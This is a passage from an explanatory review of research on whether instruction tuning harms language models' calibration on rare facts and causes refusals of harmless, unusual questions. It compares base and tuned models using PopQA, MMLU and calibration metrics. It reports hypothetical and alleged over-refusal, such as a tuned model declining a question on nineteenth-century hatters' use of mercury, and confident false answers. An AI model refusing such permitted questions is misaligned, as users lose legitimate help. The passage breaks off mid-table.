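# Instruction tuning, calibration on rare facts, and refusals of harmless unusual questions

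## What is claimed and where the claim comes from

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning, which produces the kind of tuned model that people use as a chatbot. Some researchers hold that instruction tuning has two bad side effects. The model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right, especially on facts that rarely appear in the training text, and the model refuses harmless but unusual questions.

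In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked davinci-003, a tuned model from OpenAI, who directed *The White Suit*, a Serbian film that played at Cannes in 1999. The model replied in a full sentence, without expressing doubt, that the director was Sachin Kundalkar, an Indian film-maker. The director was in fact Lazar Ristovski, who also wrote, produced and starred in the film. When given a passage about Ristovski, the same model answered correctly. Later models made similar errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

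The other side effect is that a tuned model may refuse harmless unusual questions. Suppose a user asks how nineteenth-century hatters used mercury to make felt. Hatters brushed the fur with a mercury nitrate solution, which made the fibres mat together, and the fumes poisoned many of them. This is ordinary trade history and the answer endangers nobody, but a tuned model might still reply that it cannot give instructions for handling toxic substances. That would be a safety refusal, which differs from a knowledge refusal, where a model declines because it does not know the answer.

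Neither example shows that instruction tuning caused the problem. The base model behind davinci-003 might have named the wrong director just as firmly. To show that tuning is the cause, one has to compare a model before and after tuning, and it helps to know what the tuning consists of.

### From base model to tuned model

A base model that receives the question about hatters may well continue with four more exam questions, because text that contains one such question often contains others. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this with examples to imitate. *Orca* (2023) gives a typical one: the instruction is to put some words in grammatical order, the input is "the quickly brown fox jumped", and the response is "the brown fox jumped quickly". If I is the instruction and c₁, c₂, … are the successive words or word-pieces of the response, training lowers the quantity

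loss = −Σ log p(cₜ | I, c₁ … cₜ₋₁),

which *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes as the negative log-likelihood of the completion. The loss falls as the model puts more probability on each next piece of the example answer.

Researchers disagree about how many examples instruction tuning needs. According to the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, a small, carefully chosen set is enough, because a model acquires its abilities mainly during pretraining. If that is right, instruction tuning mostly changes how a model uses the facts it already has, so it could make the model's answer about a rare fact worse without erasing the fact.

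Preference training usually follows. Judges, who may be people or another model, see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, set out the usual recipe (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). It assumes that every answer a to a request x has a hidden score r(x, a), and that the scores fix how often judges prefer one answer to another:

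P(a₁ beats a₂) = exp r(x, a₁) / [exp r(x, a₁) + exp r(x, a₂)].

When two answers have equal scores, judges choose each about half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher is chosen about 73% of the time. Developers fit a separate reward model to the judges' choices to estimate the score of any answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score, η log[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)], where π₀ is the model before this stage, π is the model in training and η sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from π₀.

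Simpler methods serve the same purpose. In rejection sampling, the main method Lin and colleagues used, the language model generates 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The reward model picks the best answer to each prompt, and the language model trains on those answers before the next round begins. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model.

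Developers can add safety examples at both stages. In supervised fine-tuning, these are harmful requests paired with refusals for the model to imitate. In preference training, they are comparisons in which the judge favours the refusal. But a developer can teach a model to follow requests with hardly any safety examples, so a model could in principle show one of the alleged side effects without the other.

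### What makes a fact rare

The natural definition of a rare fact is one that the training text seldom states. Counting these statements is hard because it requires matching names to the right people and places across billions of words, and the developers of several important models, including GPT-3, never released the text. Mallen and colleagues therefore used an easily obtained proxy, the monthly views of the Wikipedia page on the question's subject.

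They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, around this measure. Each question starts from a triple of subject, relationship and object in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A template for each of 16 relationships, such as author, capital and place of birth, turns the triple into a question, so (George Rankin, occupation, politician) becomes "What is George Rankin's occupation?" Rankin's page has 142 monthly views in *ballast evalsets*, a collection on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and datasets) that includes PopQA questions. In another copy of PopQA on the site, subjects range from 2 views to 15.1 million. Mallen and colleagues deliberately oversampled popular subjects because obscure ones would otherwise have dominated the set.

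Page views predicted accuracy for almost every relationship. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. GPT-Neo, a smaller model with 20 billion parameters, scored 25% and 16%, so the larger model's lead shrank from ten points to three on the obscure subjects. These percentages are from 2022 and are a poor guide to how much current models know. Sorting questions by page views matters here because it lets a researcher test whether tuning does more damage at one end of the popularity scale than at the other.

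The measure has weaknesses. Page views change over time, and they count readers, whereas a model learns from what people write. They also measure interest in the subject, not in each fact about it. Millions of people may read about an actor whose mother's name appears almost nowhere. A question about an obscure subject can also be easy. Mallen and colleagues found that models did well on "In what country is …?" at every level of popularity, probably because a name often gives the country away. A correct answer to such a question may be a good guess, which is little evidence that the model has stored the fact.

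### The survey and its two citations

Three researchers at Google, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), link the two side effects in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They use "long-tail knowledge" to mean anything that appears infrequently in training text, including rare entities, specialist expertise and thinly documented history. In a passage on what happens after pretraining, they write that a large amount of instruction tuning can "degrade the calibration of the model on long-tail facts". Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. They add that the model "over-generalizes safety refusals to obscure but harmless queries". They attribute the calibration claim to "empirical studies" and cite two papers at the end of the sentence on refusals.

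Badhe and colleagues also propose a mechanism. The reward model is trained on a small dataset dominated by common topics, and the language model learns to hedge or abstain on obscure questions because wrong answers reduce its reward. Yet elsewhere in the same survey they describe nearly the opposite behaviour, in which models asked about rare topics produce fluent falsehoods when they should express uncertainty, and their confidence does not fall to match their accuracy. Both could be true of different models or different questions. But a model that abstains too readily needs the opposite correction from one that answers falsely with confidence, so measurements would be useful.

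The two citations do not supply them. One, by Lin and colleagues, is about the "alignment tax", the loss of existing abilities when a model goes through RLHF. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and then applied RLHF. They measured the tax by comparing the model just before RLHF with the model after it. Both had already been tuned to follow instructions, so the comparison does not include the base model.

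The model was tested on multiple-choice questions about science, reading passages and physical common sense, on two reading comprehension sets scored by word overlap, and on translation from French to English. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Much of the paper is about reducing these losses by averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. On Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model, a refined version of the averaging raised the reading score from 37.47 to 38.93 and slightly increased how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to its own.

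This is good evidence that preference training can weaken some of a model's abilities. It is not evidence about calibration, because Lin and colleagues scored the answers but not the model's confidence in them. They also didn't sort questions by rarity, and the reading and translation tests hardly measure recall of stored facts, since the prompt supplies the text to work from. Refusals come up once, in an appendix on training problems, as a sign of a failed run in which the model suddenly stops answering or breaks off mid-sentence and the reward drops. This failure has nothing to do with caution about obscure topics.

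The other citation is to *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, in which Peng, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4's answers make better training examples than GPT-3.5's. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 52,000 instructions with GPT-4's answers. They compared the result with Alpaca, which Stanford researchers had made from the same instructions with GPT-3.5's answers. Human judges voted on responses to 252 instructions. On helpfulness, the new model received 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca 19.74%. On honesty and harmlessness, a tie was the most common verdict, and Alpaca received slightly more votes than the new model.

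The honesty vote is the closest either paper comes to measuring calibration. Peng and colleagues define an honest answer as one that gives true information and expresses uncertainty where necessary. A single vote on both qualities cannot show whether confidence tracks accuracy, and the vote compares two tuned models rather than a tuned model with an untuned one. In another test, GPT-4 graded the general quality of answers to 80 questions, and the new model beat an untuned LLaMA. Peng and colleagues also scored the overlap between the models' outputs and reference answers on about 9,000 further instructions. They did not count refusals or separate rare facts from common ones. Their phrase "longer tail" describes the spread of GPT-3.5's training answers.

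So neither citation supports either half of the claim. At most, Lin and colleagues make it plausible by analogy, because if preference training erodes translation ability, it might also erode knowledge of rare facts. Even then, the model would lose recall, and a model that has forgotten a fact can still be well calibrated if its confidence drops accordingly. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence and must be stated in a form that evidence can test.

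### Four claims in place of two sentences

Badhe and colleagues' two sentences contain at least four separate claims, any of which could hold while another fails.

- A: Tuned models are worse calibrated than base models. The test is to give the same questions to a model before and after tuning and to compare its confidence with its accuracy each time.
- B: The loss of calibration is greater on rare facts than on common ones. This takes the same test with the questions sorted by rarity. Suppose that tuning widens the gap between confidence and accuracy by ten points on common facts. If it also widens the gap by ten points on rare facts, A is true and B is false. If the figure for rare facts is thirty, both are true.
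- C: Safety training causes refusals of harmless questions. Here the comparison is between models with and without the safety examples, on questions that any sensible person would answer.
- D: Obscurity itself, and not resemblance to harmful requests, raises refusals.

D is the easiest to assume without testing because C can look so much like it. The question about the hatters is obscure, but it also mentions mercury, so if a model refuses it, the poison is the more likely cause and the refusal supports only C. A test of D needs a question that is just as obscure but doesn't involve poison, such as how the same hatters shaped a brim. D has some support if models refuse that question on safety grounds more often than an equally innocent question about a familiar trade. If a model only replies that it doesn't know how hatters shaped a brim, that is a knowledge refusal, which is not evidence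 that safety training has spread too far.

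## What it means to be calibrated on rare facts

Claims A and B are both about calibration, which is easy to confuse with accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a model that has 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, even though 30% of its answers are wrong and its confidence doesn't show which ones. A model that is right 90% of the time but has 100% confidence in every answer is more accurate but worse calibrated, because its confidence is ten points too high.

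Claim B depends on how far models' confidence departs from their accuracy on rare facts, so evidence that they get those facts wrong does not support it. Researchers measure this gap in several ways.

### ECE, the Brier score and AUROC

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

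ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 25 are right. It is ten points too confident in each bin, so its ECE is 0.10. Had it been ten points too cautious, the ECE would have been the same. The result also depends on the bins. They can cover equal ranges of confidence or hold equal numbers of answers, and Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, warn that some choices hide miscalibration.

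The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

A lower Brier score is better. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, and one given with 50% confidence adds 0.25. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) splits the score into the calibration error and the variation in correctness that remains among answers with the same confidence. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another model even if it is less well calibrated.

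AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a model's confidence in every answer rises by the same amount, its AUROC does not change.

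Two imaginary models, each right 70% of the time, show how far these measures can disagree.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% in every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 80% in right answers, 20% in wrong ones | 0.20 | 0.04 | 1 |

The second model is badly calibrated but far more useful, because a user who ignores its 20% answers will never be misled. Its fault is also easy to repair. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) rescaled the confidence of six tuned models, using a sample of answers already marked right or wrong. On average, ECE fell from 0.356 to 0.038, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.839 to 0.837. Developers can therefore easily correct the effect of instruction tuning afterwards if it only distorts the scale, but rescaling of this kind can't restore a damaged ranking.

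### Three things called confidence

All these measures need a confidence for each answer, and researchers obtain it in at least three ways.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability of the words it generates. A model assigns a probability to each word-piece as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products, so researchers often average over the pieces. The same fact can also be worded in many ways. Asked who directed *The White Suit*, a model may divide its probability between "Ristovski", "Lazar Ristovski" and "The director was Lazar Ristovski", even if it gives almost no probability to any other director.

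Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids this difficulty if the researcher counts different wordings of the same answer as matches. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each question once by choosing the most likely next token at every step, then ten more times with some randomness. They counted how many of the ten samples matched the first answer, so seven matches would mean 70% confidence. This method takes much more computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a confidence score of 100%.

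The third signal is the percentage a model states, such as "80%", when a user asks how sure it is. This is the only signal an ordinary user can see, but the model generates it as text, so it need not match the model's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and badly calibrated by another.

Average ECE for the models that Ni and colleagues tested varied widely with the measure of confidence. It was 0.356 for word probability, 0.150 for agreement among samples, and 0.371 when the models judged whether they could answer the question correctly. This last measure is similar to the stated percentage, but the model answers only yes or no.

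The choice can even determine whether tuning appears to help or harm. Cole and colleagues compared Google's base model PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. They used both clear questions and ambiguous ones, such as where "the new Fallout game" takes place, when the series has several games.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE by word probability | ECE by sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
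| Clear | PaLM | 51.7% | 0.141 | 0.103 |
| Clear | Flan-PaLM | 65.8% | 0.098 | 0.137 |
| Ambiguous | PaLM | 44.8% | 0.316 | 0.120 |
| Ambiguous | Flan-PaLM | 57.6% | 0.356 | 0.137 |

Cole and colleagues write that tuning worsened calibration when confidence was measured by word probability. Their figures show this only for the ambiguous questions, where ECE rose from 0.316 to 0.356. Measuring the tuned model's confidence by sample agreement gave a much lower ECE of 0.137 on the same questions. On the clear questions, tuning improved calibration by word probability but worsened it by agreement. The ambiguous questions may also put word probability at a disadvantage, because the model wrote out an interpretation before answering and the extra words affect the product of the word probabilities.

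After tuning, AUROC fell slightly on both sets of questions, whichever of the two signals Cole and colleagues used. The tuned model was still more useful. Using sample agreement to choose which questions to answer, it could answer 52.9% of the ambiguous ones at 80% accuracy, compared with 26.2% for PaLM, largely because it could produce more right answers. The experiment gives claim A slight and uneven support. It doesn't test claim B, because Cole and colleagues did not sort the questions by rarity.

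### How an average can hide rare facts

Sorting questions by how rare the facts are matters because errors in opposite directions cancel out when the questions are pooled. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about common facts and 100 about rare ones, always with 60% confidence. It gets 90 of the common facts right and 30 of the rare ones. Overall it is right 60% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But it is 30 points too cautious on common facts and 30 points too confident on rare ones. Rescaling its confidence cannot fix this, because every answer has the same confidence and would change by the same amount.

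Now suppose that the same model had 90% confidence on common facts and 30% on rare ones. The overall ECE would still be zero, but the model would also be calibrated within each group. The Brier score would improve from 0.24 to 0.15, and AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.81. These gains would come entirely from lower confidence on the harder group, since confidence would still not separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found much the same in a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, where a confidence score based only on the difficulty of each question had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83. A high AUROC on a mixture of common and rare facts is therefore weak evidence that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among the rare facts.

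Detommaso and colleagues similarly point out that a model could be overconfident about academic citations, underconfident about the capitals of US states, and perfectly calibrated on the two together. They use a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires confidence to match accuracy within every group of interest, including groups that overlap. Rare facts and questions about films could be two such groups.

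Li and colleagues found this in LLaMA-65B, an open model, when they measured its calibration on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Its ECE was lower on the whole exam than on most of the individual subjects. On one combination of five subjects, its ECE was only 0.02, but it was higher on each subject alone, and 250% higher on virology, the worst of the five. Some of this may be noise, because a single subject has fewer questions and small samples tend to inflate ECE. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger dataset, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

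### Confidence that stays flat as facts get rarer

Earlier research predicted that confidence would not fall enough to match accuracy on rare topics, and Badhe and colleagues repeat this prediction. Several recent studies have data on this, but they test only tuned models. They can therefore show how confident these models are about rare facts, but not whether tuning is responsible.

The most direct comparison uses PopQA, the set of questions built around Wikipedia page views. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) split the questions into common and rare facts and asked two OpenAI models to answer them and state their confidence. The prompt offered a point for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong answer. If a model declined to answer, the researchers made it give its best guess, and the figures below include those guesses.

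Ravikumar (2026) found a similar pattern in shopping recommendations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* describes giving four models the last 30 items a user had bought or reviewed and asking for ten more, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. The study counted a recommendation as correct if the item existed in the catalogue. Here "common" and "rare" refer to the popularity of another item the user had chosen, which the model did not see.

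| Model | Task | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | ECE, common | ECE, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | PopQA | 60% | 30% | 0.073 | 0.201 |
| GPT-4o mini | PopQA | 54% | 21% | 0.264 | 0.479 |
| Mistral Large | Amazon toys | 52% | 28% | 0.342 | 0.588 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon toys | 50% | 40% | 0.238 | 0.349 |

Calibration is worse on rare facts in every row. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but most of GPT-4o mini's calibration error on rare facts must be overconfidence. The model was right on only 21% of them, so underconfidence could account for at most 0.21 of its 0.479 ECE.

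The gap opens in the toy catalogue because accuracy fell by 24 points for Mistral Large and 10 for Claude, while their average confidence hardly changed. Across all combinations of model and catalogue, average confidence stayed between 67 and 86, but the share of items that existed ranged from 39% to over 99%. All four models were underconfident about films, which they nearly always named correctly, and overconfident about toys. This resembles the worked example, with nearly constant confidence that is too low for familiar material and too high for obscure material.

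Still, recommending toys tests knowledge only indirectly, so the PopQA figures are better evidence about facts. Ravikumar suspects that the models were rating how well an item would suit the user rather than the chance that it existed. The models' confidence also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When the prompt drew attention to the catalogue of local businesses, one model's average confidence rose from 75 to 86 and another's fell from 67 to 53. On that catalogue, calibration differed little between common and rare items, and Llama-3.3-70B was slightly better calibrated on the rare ones.

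A model can rank its answers well even if its average confidence is flat. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested this on ultra-rare diseases. The stated confidence of a model with 7 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.57, close to chance, but that of a model with 32 billion reached 0.905. A larger model may therefore separate its few right answers about rare subjects from its many wrong ones, even if its stated percentages are too high.

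### Familiar wrong answers

So far a rare fact has meant one about an obscure subject, but the popularity of the answer may separately affect confidence. Ni and colleagues asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured a name's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its association with the subject by the number of Wikipedia pages that mention both. They measured confidence by word probability.

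Between about 40% and 70% of ChatGPT's errors, depending on the topic, named a person or place more popular than the correct one. A model might name a film's producer instead of its director because the producer's name often appears beside the title. The tendency to give a more popular answer was strongest for birthplaces and weak for films, where the typical wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the typical correct director had pages in 21.

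The models also gave higher confidence to wrong answers that were more strongly associated with the subject. This held for all six models on films and songs, with correlations from 0.14 to 0.66 after controlling for the other measures of popularity. There was almost no correlation for basketball players, perhaps because players and their birthplaces seldom appear on the same page. Ni and colleagues stress that these correlations do not show that popularity causes the confidence.

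In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 22 open models multiple-choice questions and varied the popularity of the wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer fixed. In the "trap" version, all three wrong options were more popular than the right one. On one set of questions, the models were about 52% confident whether they chose an obscure name or a famous one, but their accuracy was 46% for obscure choices and 3.5% for famous ones.

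Most of this large contrast comes from the test's design. Only about 4% of the right answers in that set were famous, and the trap placed more popular wrong answers beside each right one, so a famous choice was almost bound to be wrong. If models were strongly drawn to famous answers, the trap should have lowered accuracy compared with randomly chosen wrong options. Instead, average accuracy across the 22 models and four sets of questions rose slightly, from 42.5% with random options to 43.8% with the trap. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that some famous names were easy to rule out because they had little to do with the question. Stronger models did become less accurate, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 65.1% to 58.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%.

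In another version, the right answer was "none of the above", and the other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. The models chose the famous name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%. The obscure names averaged about 27% each, so the models were only slightly more likely to choose a name because it was famous. The bigger problem was that they chose a name 89% of the time when none was correct.

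The pull of familiar names is therefore probably real but modest. Even so, it complicates the idea that overconfidence is mainly a problem of rare facts. Australia is a very familiar subject, yet a model that says its capital is Sydney has picked a city better known than Canberra, and may be very confident in that answer. PopQA, which sorts questions by page views, would count that error as one about a common fact. A model asked who directed an obscure film may be sure when it guesses a famous director and unsure when it guesses an obscure one. A test of claim B should therefore record how familiar the model's answer is, because sorting questions only by subject would mix these cases together.

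## What tuning does to recall and confidence on rare facts

The best-known early evidence for claim A is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They compare GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, the 57-subject exam that Li and colleagues used for LLaMA-65B. Confidence matched accuracy closely in the base model and much less closely after the later training. OpenAI did not release the base model, so few outsiders could repeat the comparison. Other developers have since released both versions of many models, so researchers can compare them directly.

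### Multiple-choice exams before and after tuning

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU. They measured a model's confidence in each option as the probability it gave to that option's letter (A, B, C or D). A tuned model normally receives a question in a chat format, with markers that divide the user's turn from the assistant's, while a base model receives plain text. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the format, they ran each tuned model twice, once with the base model's prompt and once in the chat format.

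| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned (chat) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned (same prompt) | ECE, tuned (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
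| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy improved and calibration worsened in all six pairs. With the prompt unchanged, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027, so about five-sixths of the increase came from the change in the models' weights. In each family, the larger model's ECE rose by roughly half as much as the smaller model's, or less, but three families are too few to project that trend to much bigger models.

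Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed the models an answer and asked how likely it was to be correct. Tuned models were again worse calibrated than base models. On average, they stated a confidence 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, as if they had written it, than when the same answer appeared in the user's turn. Moving the answer into the user's turn therefore improves calibration without retraining.

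Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested three more pairs of base and tuned models on three multiple-choice sets, and ECE by word probability rose in all nine comparisons. The clearest case is Mistral-7B on MMLU. Its accuracy was 59.6% before tuning and 59.7% after, but its confidence in its answers rose sharply, and its ECE went from 0.012 to 0.223.

By contrast, the ECE of the models' stated percentages fell in six of the nine comparisons. On easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82.2% of the time both before and after tuning, but its average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90%. It went from greatly underestimating its accuracy to slightly overestimating it, so ECE fell from 0.330 to 0.085. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may have found the opposite because they asked about all four options, and a model that endorses every option scores badly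 when three of the four are wrong. Tuning raised confidence in all of Proskurina and colleagues' comparisons. Whether that harms calibration depends on how confident the model was before tuning.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models start out well calibrated by word probability. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer to each question in some group but is right on only 60% of them. Moving a little probability away from those answers would lower its training loss, and pretraining tends to make such simple improvements. The argument assumes that the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up giving each answer. It applies to training that imitates text but not to preference training, which optimises a different quantity.

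Nakkiran and colleagues tested the idea on more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set. They sampled 50 answers to each question and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed, using another language model to group different wordings of the same answer. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, while tuned models were often overconfident. This held for both open factual questions and mathematics. One of the factual sets was SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. If a base model's confidence falls appropriately on hard questions, the nearly flat confidence that other researchers found in tuned models may result from tuning. But hard questions are not always about rare facts, and Nakkiran and colleagues did not sort theirs by popularity.

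### Confident errors on 22,267 questions

The most direct test of tuning on rare facts comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, a set written by trivia enthusiasts, to five pairs of models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model chose the most likely word-piece at every step, and a program looked in the output for the correct name or any alias that Wikidata lists. Confidence was the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's word-pieces,

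p̄ = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T),

where T is the number of pieces. Huang and colleagues concentrated on confident errors, which are wrong answers with p̄ of 0.95 or more. A developer who sends only low-confidence answers for checking would never catch these.

| Pair, base → tuned | Accuracy | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 3.9% → 24.8% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
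| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 2.6% → 25.6% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 2.6% → 10.7% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 3.2% → 10.5% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 3.7% → 23.5% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning because the models gave more confident answers and a larger share of those answers were wrong. LLaMA-3.1-8B gave 1,444 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 before tuning and 5,592 after, 3.9 times as many. The share that was wrong, calculated from the published counts, became 4.1 times as large. Most of the additional confident answers were right, but a calibrated model should be wrong on no more than 5% of the answers in this range. All five base models met that standard, and none of the tuned models did.

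Two annotators, who did not know which model had produced each answer, read 500 of the tuned models' confident errors and confirmed that 493 were plainly false. Not all of these errors concern obscure subjects. Mistral-7B named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*, with a confidence of 0.992. Qwen3-8B gave the capital of Saskatchewan as Saskatoon, the province's largest city, instead of Regina, with a confidence of 0.987.

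### Chat format, answer length and conflicting counts

Huang and colleagues' own control does not support their claim that most of the increase comes from the change in weights and little from the chat format. They ran three tuned models again with a bare prompt that held only the question and a space for the answer. In LLaMA-3-8B, an earlier release, confident errors dropped from 637 to 108, compared with 18 in the base model, so removing the chat format eliminated 85% of the increase. The figures were 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral-7B. With the bare prompt, the tuned models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the format does not explain the whole increase.

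Even that remainder is hard to interpret, because the prompts differed. The base models' prompt began with an instruction to give only the name, followed by two worked examples (who wrote *1984* and what the capital of France is), while the bare prompt had neither the instruction nor the examples. Examples can affect the length and accuracy of answers and the model's confidence in them. The MMLU experiment by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, which kept the prompt fixed, is better evidence that the weights alone do harm.

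The geometric mean can also overstate a model's confidence when its answers are long. Suppose a model gives the first piece of a name a probability of 0.6 and every other piece of the answer a probability close to 1. If the whole answer has three pieces, p̄ is 0.84. If the name sits in a sentence of twelve pieces, p̄ rises to 0.96 and a wrong name counts as a confident error, even though the model's probability for the name hasn't changed.

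Longer answers can also lower the average, p̄, because a sentence can be phrased in many ways and each open choice of words reduces it. One tuned version of Mistral-7B, whose answers ran to about ten pieces, made only 13 confident errors, while its base model made 186. The best check is therefore a pair of models with similarly short answers. Tülu 3, a tuned version of LLaMA-3.1-8B with a public training recipe, averaged about three pieces per answer, close to its base model's average. It still made 852 confident errors, compared with the base model's 63. Answer length cannot explain the increase in that pair, though it may explain some of the increase in others.

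Huang and colleagues also report that agreement among samples does not reveal confident errors. They drew ten samples per question, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.535 in Mistral-7B and 0.516 in Qwen3-8B, barely better than chance. But they included only answers that already had a p̄ of at least 0.95. A three-piece answer at that level has a total probability of at least 0.86, so most samples will repeat it whether it is right or wrong. The result therefore shows only that agreement adds little once word probability is very high. Agreement may still help over the full range of answers, and Cole and colleagues found that it helped a tuned model choose which questions to answer.

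When Huang and colleagues sampled from Mistral-7B's probabilities without sharpening them, agreement on its confident errors was only 53%. Agreement that low would be surprising unless many of those answers were at least a dozen tokens long. If they were, the geometric mean probably exaggerated this model's confidence.

The counts for the same models also vary from table to table. The base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B makes 38 confident errors in the main results, 23 in a breakdown by question set and 63 in the comparison with Tülu 3. Qwen3-8B's confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 with tuning in the main results, but from 92 to 924 in the breakdown. One apparent discrepancy comes from labelling, because a "base" Mistral-7B with 1,615 confident errors is the tuned model before some extra preference training. The other differences seem to come from separate runs, perhaps with different prompts.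 For the four pairs of base and tuned models that appear in both sets of results, confident errors increase at least tenfold in each set.

The main results and the breakdown disagree about accuracy. Tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in the main results but raises it on both question sets for every pair in the breakdown. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the main results show a fall from 55.3% to 45.6%, while the breakdown implies an overall rise from about 39% to 51%. The base model also gives 1,444 confident answers in one and 6,713 in the other, so they cannot be based on the same answers. In both, the tuned models are far more confident and much worse calibrated, which is good support for claim A, but neither reliably shows whether tuning made the models forget anything.

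### Whether rare facts suffer more

The breakdown by question set also allows a rough test of claim B, because PopQA contains more obscure subjects than TriviaQA.

| Pair | ECE on PopQA, base → tuned | Rise | ECE on TriviaQA, base → tuned | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.045 → 0.312 | 0.267 | 0.036 → 0.243 | 0.207 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.028 → 0.395 | 0.367 | 0.019 → 0.342 | 0.323 |
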